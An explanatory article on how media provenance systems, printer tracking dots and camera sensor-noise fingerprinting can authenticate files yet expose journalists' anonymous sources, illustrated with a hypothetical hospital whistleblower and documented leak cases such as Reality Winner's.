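# Media provenance systems and the anonymity of journalists' sources and whistleblowers

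## How media is authenticated and what an anonymous source needs

Media provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a photograph, recording or document. A provenance system attaches that history to the file in a form that other people can check, so a picture editor can see what kind of camera took a photograph, when it was taken, and which program altered it. Camera makers, software companies, broadcasters and AI developers have been building these systems into their products since the early 2020s, largely because convincing fakes have become cheap to make.

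Journalism also relies on people who must stay anonymous. A whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing from inside an organisation, can lose their job, or in some countries go to prison, if the wrong person finds out who sent the file. Authenticating a video can expose its source because the data that would convince a stranger it is genuine are mostly about the phone that recorded it, and a phone usually has one owner. The risk depends on what the data contain and who can read them.

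### The building blocks

Metadata is data stored with a file that describes the file, such as the time, place, device or author. Cameras and phones write much of it automatically. Two long-established formats for photographs are Exif and IPTC, which is named after the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft study of the field, classes both as non-secure because people can easily edit the entries. That makes ordinary metadata poor evidence that a picture is genuine. It is still just as dangerous to the photographer, because a recorded location can be accurate even if nobody has signed it.

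A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different cryptographic hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have exactly the same file. Engineers also use soft hashes, which stay the same after small edits and can therefore match a resized picture to the original in a database.

A digital signature relies on two long, mathematically related numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a video, the signer's software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can then hash the video again and use the public key to test whether the signature matches. The test fails if somebody has altered the video since it was signed. If the test passes, the holder of the private key signed this exact file, but the test doesn't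 show who that holder is.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, program, person or organisation. Its issuer, in this setting, is called a certificate authority. Verifiers keep a list of authorities they trust and accept a certificate only if it can be traced back to one of them. Web browsers use the same system to check that a bank's site belongs to the bank.

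Someone can feed a fake image to the signing program and get a valid signature. Device attestation guards against this by having the device's hardware prove that the device is genuine and runs approved software. A protected part of the chip, the secure enclave, holds a key that the phone's owner cannot extract. The chip signs a report on the state of the device, and the issuer examines the report before granting a certificate. Young and colleagues consider such hardware essential because a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance. The drawback for a source is that a particular phone has been in contact with an issuer.

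A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive the loss of metadata, and a source who knows only about metadata may not suspect it. An encoder changes the content too slightly for people to notice, and a decoder can later extract the signal, even from an altered copy. The signal is often only a tracking number that links to a fuller record in someone's database. Detection is statistical, and the IPTC (2026) guide for publishers warns of both false matches and misses.

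The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) combines these techniques in one open standard. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic announced the coalition on 22 February 2021. According to C2PA (2021), it unified the technical work of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, a news project led by Microsoft and the BBC. The result is known publicly as Content Credentials. These are signed packages of statements about a file, called manifests, and a hash ties each one to its file. AI was already part of the case for the standard at the launch, where Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described online deception as "now supercharged by advances in AI and graphics". Young and colleagues recall that interactive deepfakes were still on the horizon in 2022; by January 2026, they wanted the industry to prioritize "certifying reality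 itself". Since the launch, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe and Sony have joined the steering committee, and IPTC counted more than 400 other members in July 2026.

According to the coalition's technical working group (C2PA, 2025), checking a manifest shows whether the recorded history is well formed and free from tampering, and whether the signer is on a known trust list, but not whether the history is true. Young and colleagues write that trust in the picture therefore depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. This is awkward for anyone with good reason not to be identified as the signer.

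### What a source needs, and from whom

An anonymous source needs the file to contain no name and nothing that works like a name. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, 2013), a guide for engineers who design internet standards, defines an identifier as data that refers uniquely to one identity within some context, and gives the string "x9z32vb" as an example. A phone's serial number is just as meaningless to most people, but someone with the sales record could use it to identify the buyer.

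Observers must also be unable to tell that two files came from the same person or device, even if they don't know which one. *Anon Terminology v0.33* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), a glossary of privacy terms, gives a measure of this property, called unlinkability. Two messages are unlinkable when the observer's estimate of the probability that one person sent both stays close to one divided by the number of possible senders. In a workforce of 6,000, that is one in 6,000. If the same device's public key appears in both files, the estimate rises to near certainty, and every clue in either file then applies to both.

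Records held by third parties are a separate risk, because signing software often has to contact someone else's server. The C2PA standard provides for a trusted time-stamp, which the software usually gets over the internet from a time-stamp authority. It also recommends checking that the certificate is still valid, which requires a connection to the issuer. Cooper calls this kind of party an "enabler", meaning one that is outside the path of the message but can still observe and log. Cooper warns that an intruder may steal data from any party that stores it, even one that would never hand it over willingly.

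Names, links and stored records all make a source easier to identify by shrinking the anonymity set, which is all the people who could have produced the file, given what an observer knows. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that the set normally only shrinks, since nobody should count on an observer forgetting. The set also differs between observers with different knowledge, so the same file can leave a source well hidden from one and exposed to another.

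Five kinds of observer matter to a source's anonymity. The public sees what the newspaper publishes. The newsroom has the file as it arrived and usually knows how it arrived. The platform, meaning the messaging service or social network that carries the file, has records of accounts, network addresses and times. The certificate issuer may know which devices or customers requested certificates. A state or an employer with legal power can try to compel all the others to hand over records, and an employer also has many records of its own. Cooper distinguishes observers from eavesdroppers because observers have at least tacit permission to handle the data, so a source who thinks only about intruders will overlook them.

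IPTC recommends that publishers use "clean slate stamping", in which the newsroom strips all C2PA metadata from a clip before publication and adds a new manifest with its own identity and only the details it is willing to vouch for. Readers learn that the newspaper stands behind the clip, but the newsroom, and anyone who obtains its records, may still know exactly who filmed it. IPTC quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz, formerly of Getty Images: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." Reinitz recommends that creators prove who they are to a news organisation, which then signs in public. This gives creators only partial anonymity, because an editor knows who they are even though readers don't.

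### A clip from a hospital

Suppose an employee of a hospital with 6,000 staff finds a fire exit chained shut. She films it on her phone at 3:10 on a Tuesday morning and sends the clip to a reporter through a messaging app. The newspaper posts the file as it arrived, with the capture time and phone model still attached. The file may be unsigned, or her phone may have signed it with either a key it uses for everything she films or a key it discards after one file. Neither key's certificate contains her name.

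The table shows what each observer could learn, leaving aside what the picture and sound give away.

| Observer | Unsigned file | Signed with a reused key | Signed with a one-use key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Capture time and phone model | The same, plus a link to every other published file with that key | Capture time and phone model, now with a signature behind them |
| The newsroom | As the public, plus the account that sent the clip | The same, plus a link to anything she sent earlier, even from another account | As for the unsigned file, with a signature to check |
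| The platform | Her account, network address and time of sending | The same, plus a link between her accounts, if the platform can read the file | As for the unsigned file |
| The issuer | Nothing | Which phone holds the key, and so which phone signed all the files | Which phone received this certificate and its others, if the issuer kept a log |
| A state or employer with legal power | Staff rotas and door records, plus whatever it can compel from newsroom and platform | The same, plus the issuer's record, which covers all her files at once | The same, plus the issuer's log, if there is one |

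A one-use key protects the source from people who can see only the files. It protects her from the issuer, and from anyone who can compel the issuer, only if no log links certificates to phones. She cannot tell from the file whether such a log exists. Even without a log, the hospital may be able to identify her from the staff rota.

The capture time and the phone model look harmless enough. Say that 240 of the 6,000 employees were on duty at that hour, and that 150 of the 6,000 carry that model of phone. Neither group is small. But if night staff choose their phones as everybody else does, only one in 40 of the 240 has the right one:

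6,000 × (240 ÷ 6,000) × (150 ÷ 6,000) = 6

The hospital could interview all six in a morning. Deleting the phone model from the metadata would not widen the group back to 240 if the signature remained and only that model could produce it.

Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest measuring anonymity by Shannon's entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions an observer would still have to ask to find the person. This is log₂ 6,000, or about 12.6, for 6,000 equally likely people and 2.6 for six, so the two ordinary facts about her that narrowed the group to six removed about ten questions.

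Even six may overstate her anonymity. If she had complained about the exit a month earlier, managers might see a 75 per cent chance that she was the source and a 5 per cent chance for each of the other five, and the figure would fall to 1.4. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that a larger set changes nothing for the "likely suspects" in it, so hiring another thousand people would not help her.

A reused key can narrow the candidates further by linking the file to others she has signed. If she had once anonymously posted a signed clip of the hospital car park on a Sunday when 15 per cent of the staff were at work, each of the other five would have a 15 per cent chance of having worked that day too. There would be a 44 per cent chance (0.85⁵) that none of them had, which would leave her as the only candidate. With one-use keys, the car park clip would have added nothing unless something else connected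 the two files.

These calculations leave out what the footage itself reveals. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume for most of their definitions that an attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of a message. That assumption fits encrypted email better than video, because a clip can reveal where the person filming stood and often includes a voice.

### When real footage passes for fake

Signing could also help the employee, because the hospital can answer that her clip is a fake, and if people believe it, she has taken the risk for nothing. In March 2026, after a video spread of patients lying on the floor of the emergency centre at Ghana's Korle-Bu Teaching Hospital, the chief executive, Yakubu Seidu Adam, said the video might be fabricated. DUBAWA's *Viral video of patients on Korle-Bu floor is not AI-generated* (2026) rated that claim false. The checkers found a similar scene on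 the emergency ward, and several AI-detection tools gave no credible evidence that the video was generated. The conditions on that ward had persisted, but a hospital could quickly unchain a fire exit before anyone checked.

Such denials are common among the disputed files that reach specialists. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which analyses suspect media. WITNESS (2026) found that about a third of the cases submitted involved authentic media that political actors or confused audiences had wrongly labelled as AI. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana, for example, dismissed a genuine recording of his own campaign speech as doctored. People submit only files they already doubt, so the figure does not apply to footage in general, but it does show that specialists spend much of their time defending real recordings. Researchers call the benefit that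 a liar draws from general doubt the liar's dividend. As a result of it, human rights and humanitarian workers have to prove that an event happened at all, according to WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026).

Detection software offers limited help. WITNESS lists compression, background noise, people talking over one another and a shortage of data on local languages and accents as reasons audio detectors fail. Many secretly recorded conversations have these problems.

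People in far worse positions than a hospital employee can also be disbelieved. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed that it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the victims then had to prove that their deaths and grief were real. They also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Bluesky users thought he was AI-generated because the lettering on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on mass-produced textiles.

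A signature from a genuine camera would have directly answered the charge that no camera was there. It would not have shown who fired a missile or whether a scene was staged, and it would have persuaded only people who trusted the device and the issuer. Many of those who rejected the Minab photograph distrusted the government that published it, and that government's own signature would have done little to persuade them. Within those limits, a signed clip still gives a source evidence that a hostile stranger can check without taking a reporter's word for it.

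Leaving a file unsigned may also become a greater disadvantage. IPTC expects that audiences may become more suspicious of content without provenance information, and hopes that the absence of this information will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. Young and colleagues see a danger in this and ask the industry for research and public education so that authentic media without credentials does not lose its credibility. If IPTC's hope comes true before that work is done, an employee who leaves her clip unsigned for safety will make it easier for the hospital to call it a fake.

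## Printer tracking dots and camera sensor noise: forensic measurements

Investigators can tie a printed page or a photograph to the device that made it, even if the source posts the page in an envelope or deletes the photograph's metadata. Most colour laser printers put a faint pattern of yellow dots on every colour page, which printer makers added to catch counterfeiters. Where researchers have decoded the pattern, it gives the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Tiny, unintended manufacturing flaws in a camera's image sensor leave the same faint noise in picture after picture. After identifying the device, investigators still need some other record to link it to a person.

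### From banknotes to ordinary pages

Investigators examined copies for clues to leaks well before tracking dots existed. Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper*, an essay for Logic magazine, recounts how activists raided a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 and sent copies of its files to newspapers. Xerox helped the FBI establish that the copies came from a Xerox 660 and gave it a list of customers who leased that model, then declined to cooperate further. The FBI had more than 200 agents on the case but never prosecuted anyone.

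Fuji Xerox, a Japanese-American joint venture, developed the first version of the tracking-dot code in the mid-1980s because colour copiers were becoming good enough to counterfeit banknotes. According to Anzuoni, Japan's government was the first to require traceable marks. The United States never passed such a law, but industry insiders reported that officials had made clear to manufacturers that a machine without the marks could be difficult to sell there.

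*Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mainly on US Federal Reserve and European Union documents, dates the organised international system to about 1993. A study group of central banks negotiated it with the Japan Business Machine Makers Association, and the makers agreed to what the documents call a voluntary arrangement. Each company had its machines print the dots and sent the association a yearly list of codes. Police forces received decoding software called BITMAP on floppy disks, which were going to about 23 countries by 1998.

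An officer who scanned a forged note with BITMAP apparently learned only which company had made the printer. To find the particular machine, the officer had to ask that company's designated contact. Some companies were slow to answer, and by 1997 the study group was collecting their names. A code on the page was therefore of limited use unless whoever held the matching record cooperated.

The system spread beyond banknotes. In 2003 Europol persuaded the Council of the European Union to fund a BITMAP centre, whose database would include personal data on companies and people connected with its cases. By 2007, Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. *Tracking dots in printers* presents this as a typical case of surveillance expanding inside an institution. That may be right, but "documents" could easily include forged passports and certificates, and the comparison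 doesn't show that anybody was looking for a leaker.

The public learned of the dots in October 2004, when the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police in the Netherlands were using them against a gang that forged train tickets. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004) added that the police had traced individual printers through the chain of vendors. In November, the magazine PC World reported that manufacturers marked pages at the request of the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting.

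The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, then started an investigation. Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, told EFF that the company considered each Secret Service request separately and identified machines only when the document was suspected currency, never for pamphlets or letters. EFF found this "somewhat comforting" but pointed out that no law required either the company or the government to follow this practice.

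### Reading the DocuColor code

EFF's researchers printed test sheets at copy shops around San Francisco and asked supporters to send in more. They began with the Xerox DocuColor, a line of high-volume printers common in such shops. At first they read each column of dots as an eight-bit number. They couldn't interpret the resulting values and wondered whether Xerox had encrypted the code, but it was unencrypted. Musgrove (2005) reported in *Sleuths Crack Tracking Code Discovered in Color Printers* that EFF spent months collecting samples and then gave them to an intern, who came back with the results in about a week.

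In one experiment, the team printed the same page repeatedly on one machine and compared the dots. According to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*, the right-hand part of the grid stayed the same while other parts changed gradually. The fixed part held the printer's serial number, and the changing parts held the date and time.

EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes the code in full. The printer places pale yellow dots on a grid 15 columns wide and 8 rows high, which measures about half an inch by one inch. It repeats this pattern across the whole page, so a torn-off piece may be enough to read the code. The dots are hard to see because they contrast so little with white paper. The top row and the leftmost column are used to detect reading errors. The other 14 columns have seven positions each, or 98 in all, although about four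 of those columns were typically unused.

Each of the seven rows has a value, from 64 at the top down through 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1 at the bottom. A dot counts as its row's value and a gap counts as nothing, and adding up a column gives a number. EFF's own example is the serial number 00654321. The printer splits it into pairs of digits, 00, 65, 43 and 21, and puts one pair in each of columns 14, 13, 12 and 11. On the page, those four columns look like this:

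| Row | Column 11 | Column 12 | Column 13 | Column 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | | ● | ● | ● |
| 64 | | | ● | |
| 32 | | ● | | |
| 16 | ● | | | |
| 8 | | ● | | |
| 4 | ● | | | |
| 2 | | ● | | |
| 1 | ● | ● | ● | |
| Total | 21 | 43 | 65 | 00 |

Column 13 has dots worth 64 and 1, which total 65. The totals, read from right to left, give the serial number, 00 65 43 21.

The parity row makes the number of dots in every column odd. Column 13 has two dots in its value rows, so the printer adds a third at the top, while column 11 already has three and gets none. The leftmost column does the same for the rows. If a speck of dust is mistaken for a dot, one row and one column will each have an even count, and the error is where they cross.

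Peter Buck found that column 10 of the grid shows whether a page was printed or photocopied (ScienceBlogs, 2018). The column is full of dots on a printed page and empty, apart from the parity dot, on a photocopy. Researchers had taken it for a separator between the serial number and the date. Buck also decoded a different pattern, used by HP, Kyocera, Lexmark and Ricoh, which likewise includes the time of printing.

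The dots reveal information even without customer records. Seth Schoen, who led the EFF work, told Tom's Hardware that, given two pages, he could tell whether they came from the same printer and which was printed first. A reused signing key creates the same kind of link. If a newspaper had published two leaked pages from one DocuColor, a careful reader could have worked out that they came from the same printer, even if nobody knew where it was.

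The Secret Service confirmed to Musgrove that the marks existed and called them "strictly a countermeasure to prevent illegal activity specific to counterfeiting". Musgrove could not establish whether they had ever led to an arrest. EFF sent records requests to ten federal agencies, and reports that the Treasury's Bureau of Engraving and Printing released documents in response in December 2008. Some of the records EFF obtained suggested that all the major makers of colour laser printers had secretly agreed with governments to keep their output traceable. In 2015 EFF said it still didn't know whether this was correct, and offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that wanted to deny it.

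### How many printers leave dots

EFF had examined the dot patterns by eye. Richter, Escher and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden wrote software to find and read them automatically, which they described in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018). They tested 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, according to the university's *Geheime Daten auf dem Druckpapier?* (2018). Most of the printers left dots, and the paper's abstract describes the codes as embedded in "nearly all modern colour laser printers".

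The dots followed four patterns. Help Net Security's *Researchers release app that masks printers’ tracking dots* reports that one of the four was new to the public, which agrees with the abstract. EFF had published the DocuColor code in 2005, so The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) cannot be right that all four were previously undiscovered. The Register article gives the patterns' capacities as 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits. Even the smallest can encode about 280 trillion values, far more than are needed to number every printer ever sold.

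The Dresden team found no codes on pages from Brother, Samsung or Tektronix machines. EFF's older list of printers also shows no dots for the four Samsung models it covers, but it shows dots for two Brother models. The two groups may have tested different machines. EFF warns that a "no" on its list means only that nobody saw yellow dots.

None of these collections is a random sample of office printers. EFF relied on copy shops and volunteers. TU Dresden's *DFD Printer Data Set*, available to other researchers, pools pages from three collections and covers 213 printers of 132 models. The figures support the claim that tracking dots are widespread across the industry, but they can't establish what percentage of printers in use produce them.

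Richter and colleagues had both forensic and privacy aims. A printer leaves unplanned traces on paper, such as slight irregularities in how it lays down toner, but these usually identify only the model. The researchers proposed that examiners combine these traces with the tracking dots, which can identify the individual machine. They also announced a free toolkit, DEDA, that reads the dots and can anonymise a page.

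Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York and had found dots in nearly all of its publications, later tried the toolkit on one page each from a Xerox PrimeLink C9065 and a smaller DocuColor. It found nothing on either page, although ultraviolet light had shown tracking codes on the DocuColor one. Anzuoni suspects that the manufacturers changed their codes after the Dresden work became known, or that these machines use a pattern the toolkit doesn't include. In either case, a clean result is weak evidence that a page has no marks.

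### Printers sold in 2025 and 2026

Little is publicly known about tracking codes in the newest printers. When EFF stopped updating its list in 2017, it warned that all recent commercial colour laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code, "not necessarily using yellow dots", including models it had listed as clean. As far as EFF knew, printers that use other technologies do not deliberately encode their serial numbers. No survey on the scale of TU Dresden's appears to have covered models sold in 2025 or 2026. The manufacturers that TU Dresden asked would not say why their printers produced the dots or who had commissioned them.

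The best recent evidence that printers still add tracking dots comes from trading cards. In January 2025, collectors examined supposed Pokémon prototypes from 1995 and 1996 that the grading company CGC had certified as authentic, and found that many had tracking dots showing they were printed in 2024. CGC acknowledged the problem and asked for the cards back. At least one printer in use in 2024 was therefore still adding dots that outsiders could decode, though this doesn't show when it was bought. The dots also worked as a provenance system should, by revealing the true date of cards that sellers had misdated.

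### From the printer to a person

A serial number identifies a printer, but linking it to a person depends on who keeps records. EFF's 2005 paper describes the usual way to make that link. A distributor records the buyer's details at the time of sale, and an investigator who has read the serial number asks the distributor to look it up. This identifies the owner, which may be a copy shop or an employer with thousands of staff.

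Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether the codes were compatible with European rules. The justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, replied on 23 January 2008. In *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, Frattini (2008) wrote that the Commission knew of no specific law on tracking mechanisms in printers and copiers, and that the information did not necessarily relate to an identifiable individual. He added that where it did identify people, the processing might violate the rights to privacy and to protection of personal data, but he did not say how often that would happen.

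When the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein (ULD) was buying a combined printer, copier and scanner, it asked the dealer whether the machine added an identifying code. The dealer didn't know, and the manufacturer sent a standard letter about banknote recognition. ULD's *Vorsicht* (2019) reports that after the machine arrived, staff made copies on every colour setting and found yellow dots on all of them using a pocket microscope. They saw none on black-and-white pages, though ULD cautioned that such pages might carry another kind of code. The manual, the specifications and the maker's website did not mention the dots.

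ULD could not decode the dot pattern and only presumed that it held the serial number and time. Its legal conclusion relied on the printer's activity log, which was on by default and visible to anyone who used the device. With the log, someone could trace a page to an individual computer and, depending on the settings, to a user account. ULD therefore concluded that the code was personal data, at least in combination with the log. It also argued that a machine that secretly marks pages, with no way to turn the marks off, does not meet the requirement of data protection by design in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This was a regulator's opinion about its own printer, and it did not require manufacturers to change anything. ULD kept the machine, restricted its functions and told its staff about the dots.

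The log matters just as much to the hospital employee who found the chained fire exit. Suppose that, instead of filming it, she had printed a safety report about it on a ward's colour printer at 3:10 in the morning and posted the pages to a reporter. If 30 people use that printer, the serial number in the dots narrows the 6,000 staff to 30. Checking the time of printing against the log could then narrow the 30 to one account. If the log also records file names, the hospital could search it for the report and find her without using the dots. Anyone who claims that the dots exposed a source, as some accounts do about the American intelligence contractor Reality Winner, therefore has to rule out that the source was found through the log alone.

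Scanning the pages would not necessarily help her. ULD made two scans in a row on its machine, and the metadata of both PDF files included the scanner's manufacturer and model. Each file also had its own identifying string, but the first 12 characters were the same in both. ULD suspected that this shared part encoded the scanner's serial number.

### Sensor noise in cameras

A camera sensor is a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. Slight variations in the silicon make some cells read a fraction of a per cent too bright and others a fraction too dark, and these errors persist for years. Researchers call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan showed in 2006 that it could identify an individual camera.

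A simplified model explains why. For each pixel,

recorded brightness = L + L × K + N

where L is the brightness a perfect sensor would have recorded, K is that cell's own small error, and N is random noise. N changes with every shot, but K does not. If an examiner has enough photographs from one camera, software can strip out the scenes and average what remains. The random noise then tends to cancel, and an estimate of K for every cell is left over, often called the camera's fingerprint. The examiner measures how closely the noise in a disputed photograph agrees with the fingerprint and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A low threshold produces false matches, and a high one misses true ones.

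Goljan, Fridrich and Tomáš Filler tested camera identification by sensor noise in *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (2009), using more than a million Flickr images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. The method missed 2.4 per cent of true matches and matched a photograph to the wrong camera in fewer than 2.4 of every 100,000 comparisons.

Those figures are impressive for testing one suspected camera, but less so for searching through many. If the hospital could compare a photograph with fingerprints from 6,000 employees' phones, a false-match rate of up to 0.000024 would produce up to 0.14 expected false matches, so roughly one search in seven could point to somebody who didn't take the photograph. A search through a million cameras could produce 24 false matches.

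The 2009 error rates also come from an earlier generation of cameras. A modern phone combines several exposures, smooths noise and sharpens edges before saving a picture, and this processing can leave patterns of its own. In *A Leak in PRNU Based Source Identification* (2021), Massimo Iuliani, Marco Fontani and Alessandro Piva tested more than 240,000 pairs of images from 54 recent smartphone models. They found high rates of false matches for many Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei devices, because different phones of the same model shared part of their noise. They could not trace the problem to any particular model, firmware version or type of scene, and called for the method to be reconsidered on recent devices.

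Later work has traced some false matches to specific causes. Jan Butora and Patrick Bas showed in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution* (2024) that Adobe's Lightroom and Photoshop add a faint repeating pattern, 128 pixels square, when they convert a high-precision image to an ordinary 8-bit one. Photographs from unrelated cameras can then appear to match because they went through the same software. Adobe told the researchers that the pattern was dithering, a standard way to hide bands in smooth areas of colour. David Vázquez-Padín and colleagues identified another cause in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025). When an iPhone blurs the background of a portrait, it adds artificial noise to the blurred area, and two iPhones can add similar noise. Excluding those areas from the comparison greatly reduced the false matches.

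These repairs depend on knowing which software processed the picture, so an examiner cannot safely apply the 2009 error rates to a phone of unknown history. False matches are most likely between phones of the same model, and in the hospital employee's case the capture time and phone model had already narrowed the candidates to six people who all carry that model. Sensor noise would be least reliable for telling those six apart, and a manager who trusted it could dismiss the wrong person. Her clip would also be harder to match than a photograph, because image stabilisation shifts and crops each frame of a video and messaging apps compress it heavily.

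The camera studies compared pictures whose origin the researchers already knew or could infer, and none involved a leak. An examiner who has a single anonymous photograph and nothing to compare it with cannot identify who took it. But the examiner would not need the camera itself. In the Flickr test, Goljan and colleagues built their fingerprints from pictures people had posted online, so a source who posts photographs under her own name may already have supplied the comparison.

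## Documented cases of sources exposed by files and printing records

In four American leak cases with detailed public records, investigators relied heavily on logs of who had opened or printed a document, then looked for signs that one of those people had been in contact with the journalist. Marks and metadata in the leaked files played a smaller part, or a part that outsiders cannot confirm. In two other cases, a newsroom published a photograph without removing its metadata, which alone was enough to reveal a location.

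### Reality Winner and the printer dots

Reality Winner was an Air Force veteran who worked for a contractor at a government facility in Georgia. In May 2017, she anonymously mailed a top-secret National Security Agency (NSA) report to The Intercept, an American investigative news site. The report described a Russian military hacking campaign against US voting systems. The Intercept published a story about the report on 5 June, along with scanned pages that still had faint yellow dots.

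Readers noticed the dots within about a day. One of them, Tim Bennett, used EFF's online decoder to find a printer number and a print time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017. Errata Security (2017), a computer security blog, explained that the NSA logs every job on its printers and could therefore match the dots to a person. The idea that the dots had caught Winner spread quickly, including through Boing Boing's *Reality Winner was outed by invisible dot patterns added by printers* (2017). Fortune (2018) wrote that the dots "no doubt clinched the case", but noted that the FBI had not mentioned them in its court filings.

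Justin Garrick, an FBI special agent, described the investigation in two sworn statements, *Application for a Search Warrant* (2017) on 3 June and *Criminal Complaint* (2017) two days later. On 30 May, The Intercept had told the agency about its planned story and given it a copy of the document. The agency's staff saw that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. They audited use of the document and found that six people had printed it. They then checked all six people's desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept.

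Those emails apparently had nothing to do with the leak. On 30 March, about five weeks before the date of the report, Winner wrote from a personal account to ask for transcripts of a podcast, and a reply the next day confirmed her subscription. Any of the six who had emailed about the podcast would have looked just as suspicious.

Garrick also had evidence that on 9 May Winner had searched the agency's classified system, found the report and printed it, although it had no connection with her job. Her computer history showed that she printed no other intelligence report that month. On 24 May, a reporter from The Intercept had texted pictures of the pages to a government contractor he knew, asked whether they were genuine, and mentioned that they had arrived in an envelope postmarked Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. The contractor thought the document was a fake but told the agency about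 the exchange around 1 June. Two days later, Garrick spoke to Winner at her home, and she admitted printing the report, removing it and mailing it.

Garrick did not mention tracking dots in either statement, but wrote that both left out some of what investigators knew, so someone may still have read the dots. If the agency's copy was as sharp as the published one, its staff could have decoded them before the public saw them. The decoded date matches the date on which Winner printed the report, and the exact time might have distinguished her from the other five without any emails.

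However, the dots could identify a person only with the print logs, which had already produced six names without them. Removing the dots from the copy would not have changed the audit. The public decoding also came too late to help investigators, who had arrested Winner two days before the story appeared. On 6 June, Fortune (2017) more accurately called the traces on work computers "a far bigger giveaway than the dots".

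The Intercept helped expose Winner while trying to verify the document. It showed the pages to a contractor and then to the agency that had written them, and the creases in its copy indicated that the source had printed it. In a statement that July, the editor-in-chief of The Intercept (2017) accepted responsibility and said its practices "fell short" at several points. The site had not known who its source was. The editor also pointed out that asking an institution about its own sensitive document always puts the source at some risk. A newsroom that could check a document's origin by itself could avoid that risk, though a printed page gives it little to check.

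A court sentenced Winner to 63 months in prison in August 2018. The Intercept (2018) again acknowledged shortcomings when it reported the sentence, but wrote that the government had used "multiple methods" to find her quickly. After criticism from the New York Times, The Intercept (2020) said an outside lawyer and an in-house lawyer at its parent company had separately reviewed the episode and reached the same conclusions. It also said it had adopted new security principles.

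### Photographs that gave away a place

Errata Security compared the dots to a mistake Vice magazine made in 2012, when it published a photograph of John McAfee, the founder of an antivirus company, with GPS coordinates still in its Exif metadata. The coordinates revealed the location of McAfee, who was a fugitive. Readers needed only ordinary software to read them, not records from an employer or a printer manufacturer. Because McAfee wasn't a confidential source, the case doesn't show how often metadata exposes whistleblowers.

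The Washington Post had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it published a photograph of an anonymous hacker without removing a town's name from the metadata. The name of a town is less precise than coordinates, but combined with an age or job mentioned in an article, it might narrow the possibilities to a few people.

The blog Errata Security mentions a New York Times file from the documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, in which black bars covered text that was still in the file. This exposed information the newspaper had meant to hide, but it did not expose a source. The blog also reports that Microsoft Office files in the election leaks published by WikiLeaks contained traces of people who had opened and then accidentally saved them. Such traces can point to someone who handled the file after the leak, so they are poor evidence of who leaked it.

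### Perez-Lugones and the copied pages

Winner's agency knew who had printed the report. In the case of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, the employer could also retrieve copies of the printed pages. He was a systems administrator for a government contractor in Maryland and had access to classified networks. Prosecutors accuse him of passing classified information to Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter. FBI special agent Matthew Johnson set out the allegations in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (2026), which includes an earlier statement by another agent, Keith Starr.

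According to Johnson, five Washington Post articles contained information from reports that Perez-Lugones had recently printed or viewed. Natanson co-wrote each article with others.

| Article | Alleged access | What matched |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Printed a report on 28 October | Direct quotations, including three of four bullet points |
| 11 November 2025 | Printed a summary on 5 November | Direct quotations, with no other classified information in the article |
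| 8 December 2025 | Printed a report on 4 December | Direct quotations and a summary of other parts |
| 6 January 2026 | Viewed a report on 5 January | Specific numbers |
| 9 January 2026 | Viewed a report on 8 January | A summary of parts of the report |

Perez-Lugones apparently tried to keep the first report out of the print log. Starr alleged that Perez-Lugones took screenshots of it, pasted them into a Word file called "Microsoft Word - Document1", and printed the file. A log of file names would have shown nothing unusual, but the employer could also retrieve the printed pages, which contained the screenshots.

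The Intercept's *FBI’s Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026) explains that some commercial systems can save an image of every printed page as well as log print jobs. PaperCut, for example, has an optional archive that does this in the background, so employees may not know about it. Administrators decide how long to keep the copies. Neither Starr nor Johnson named the software in this case.

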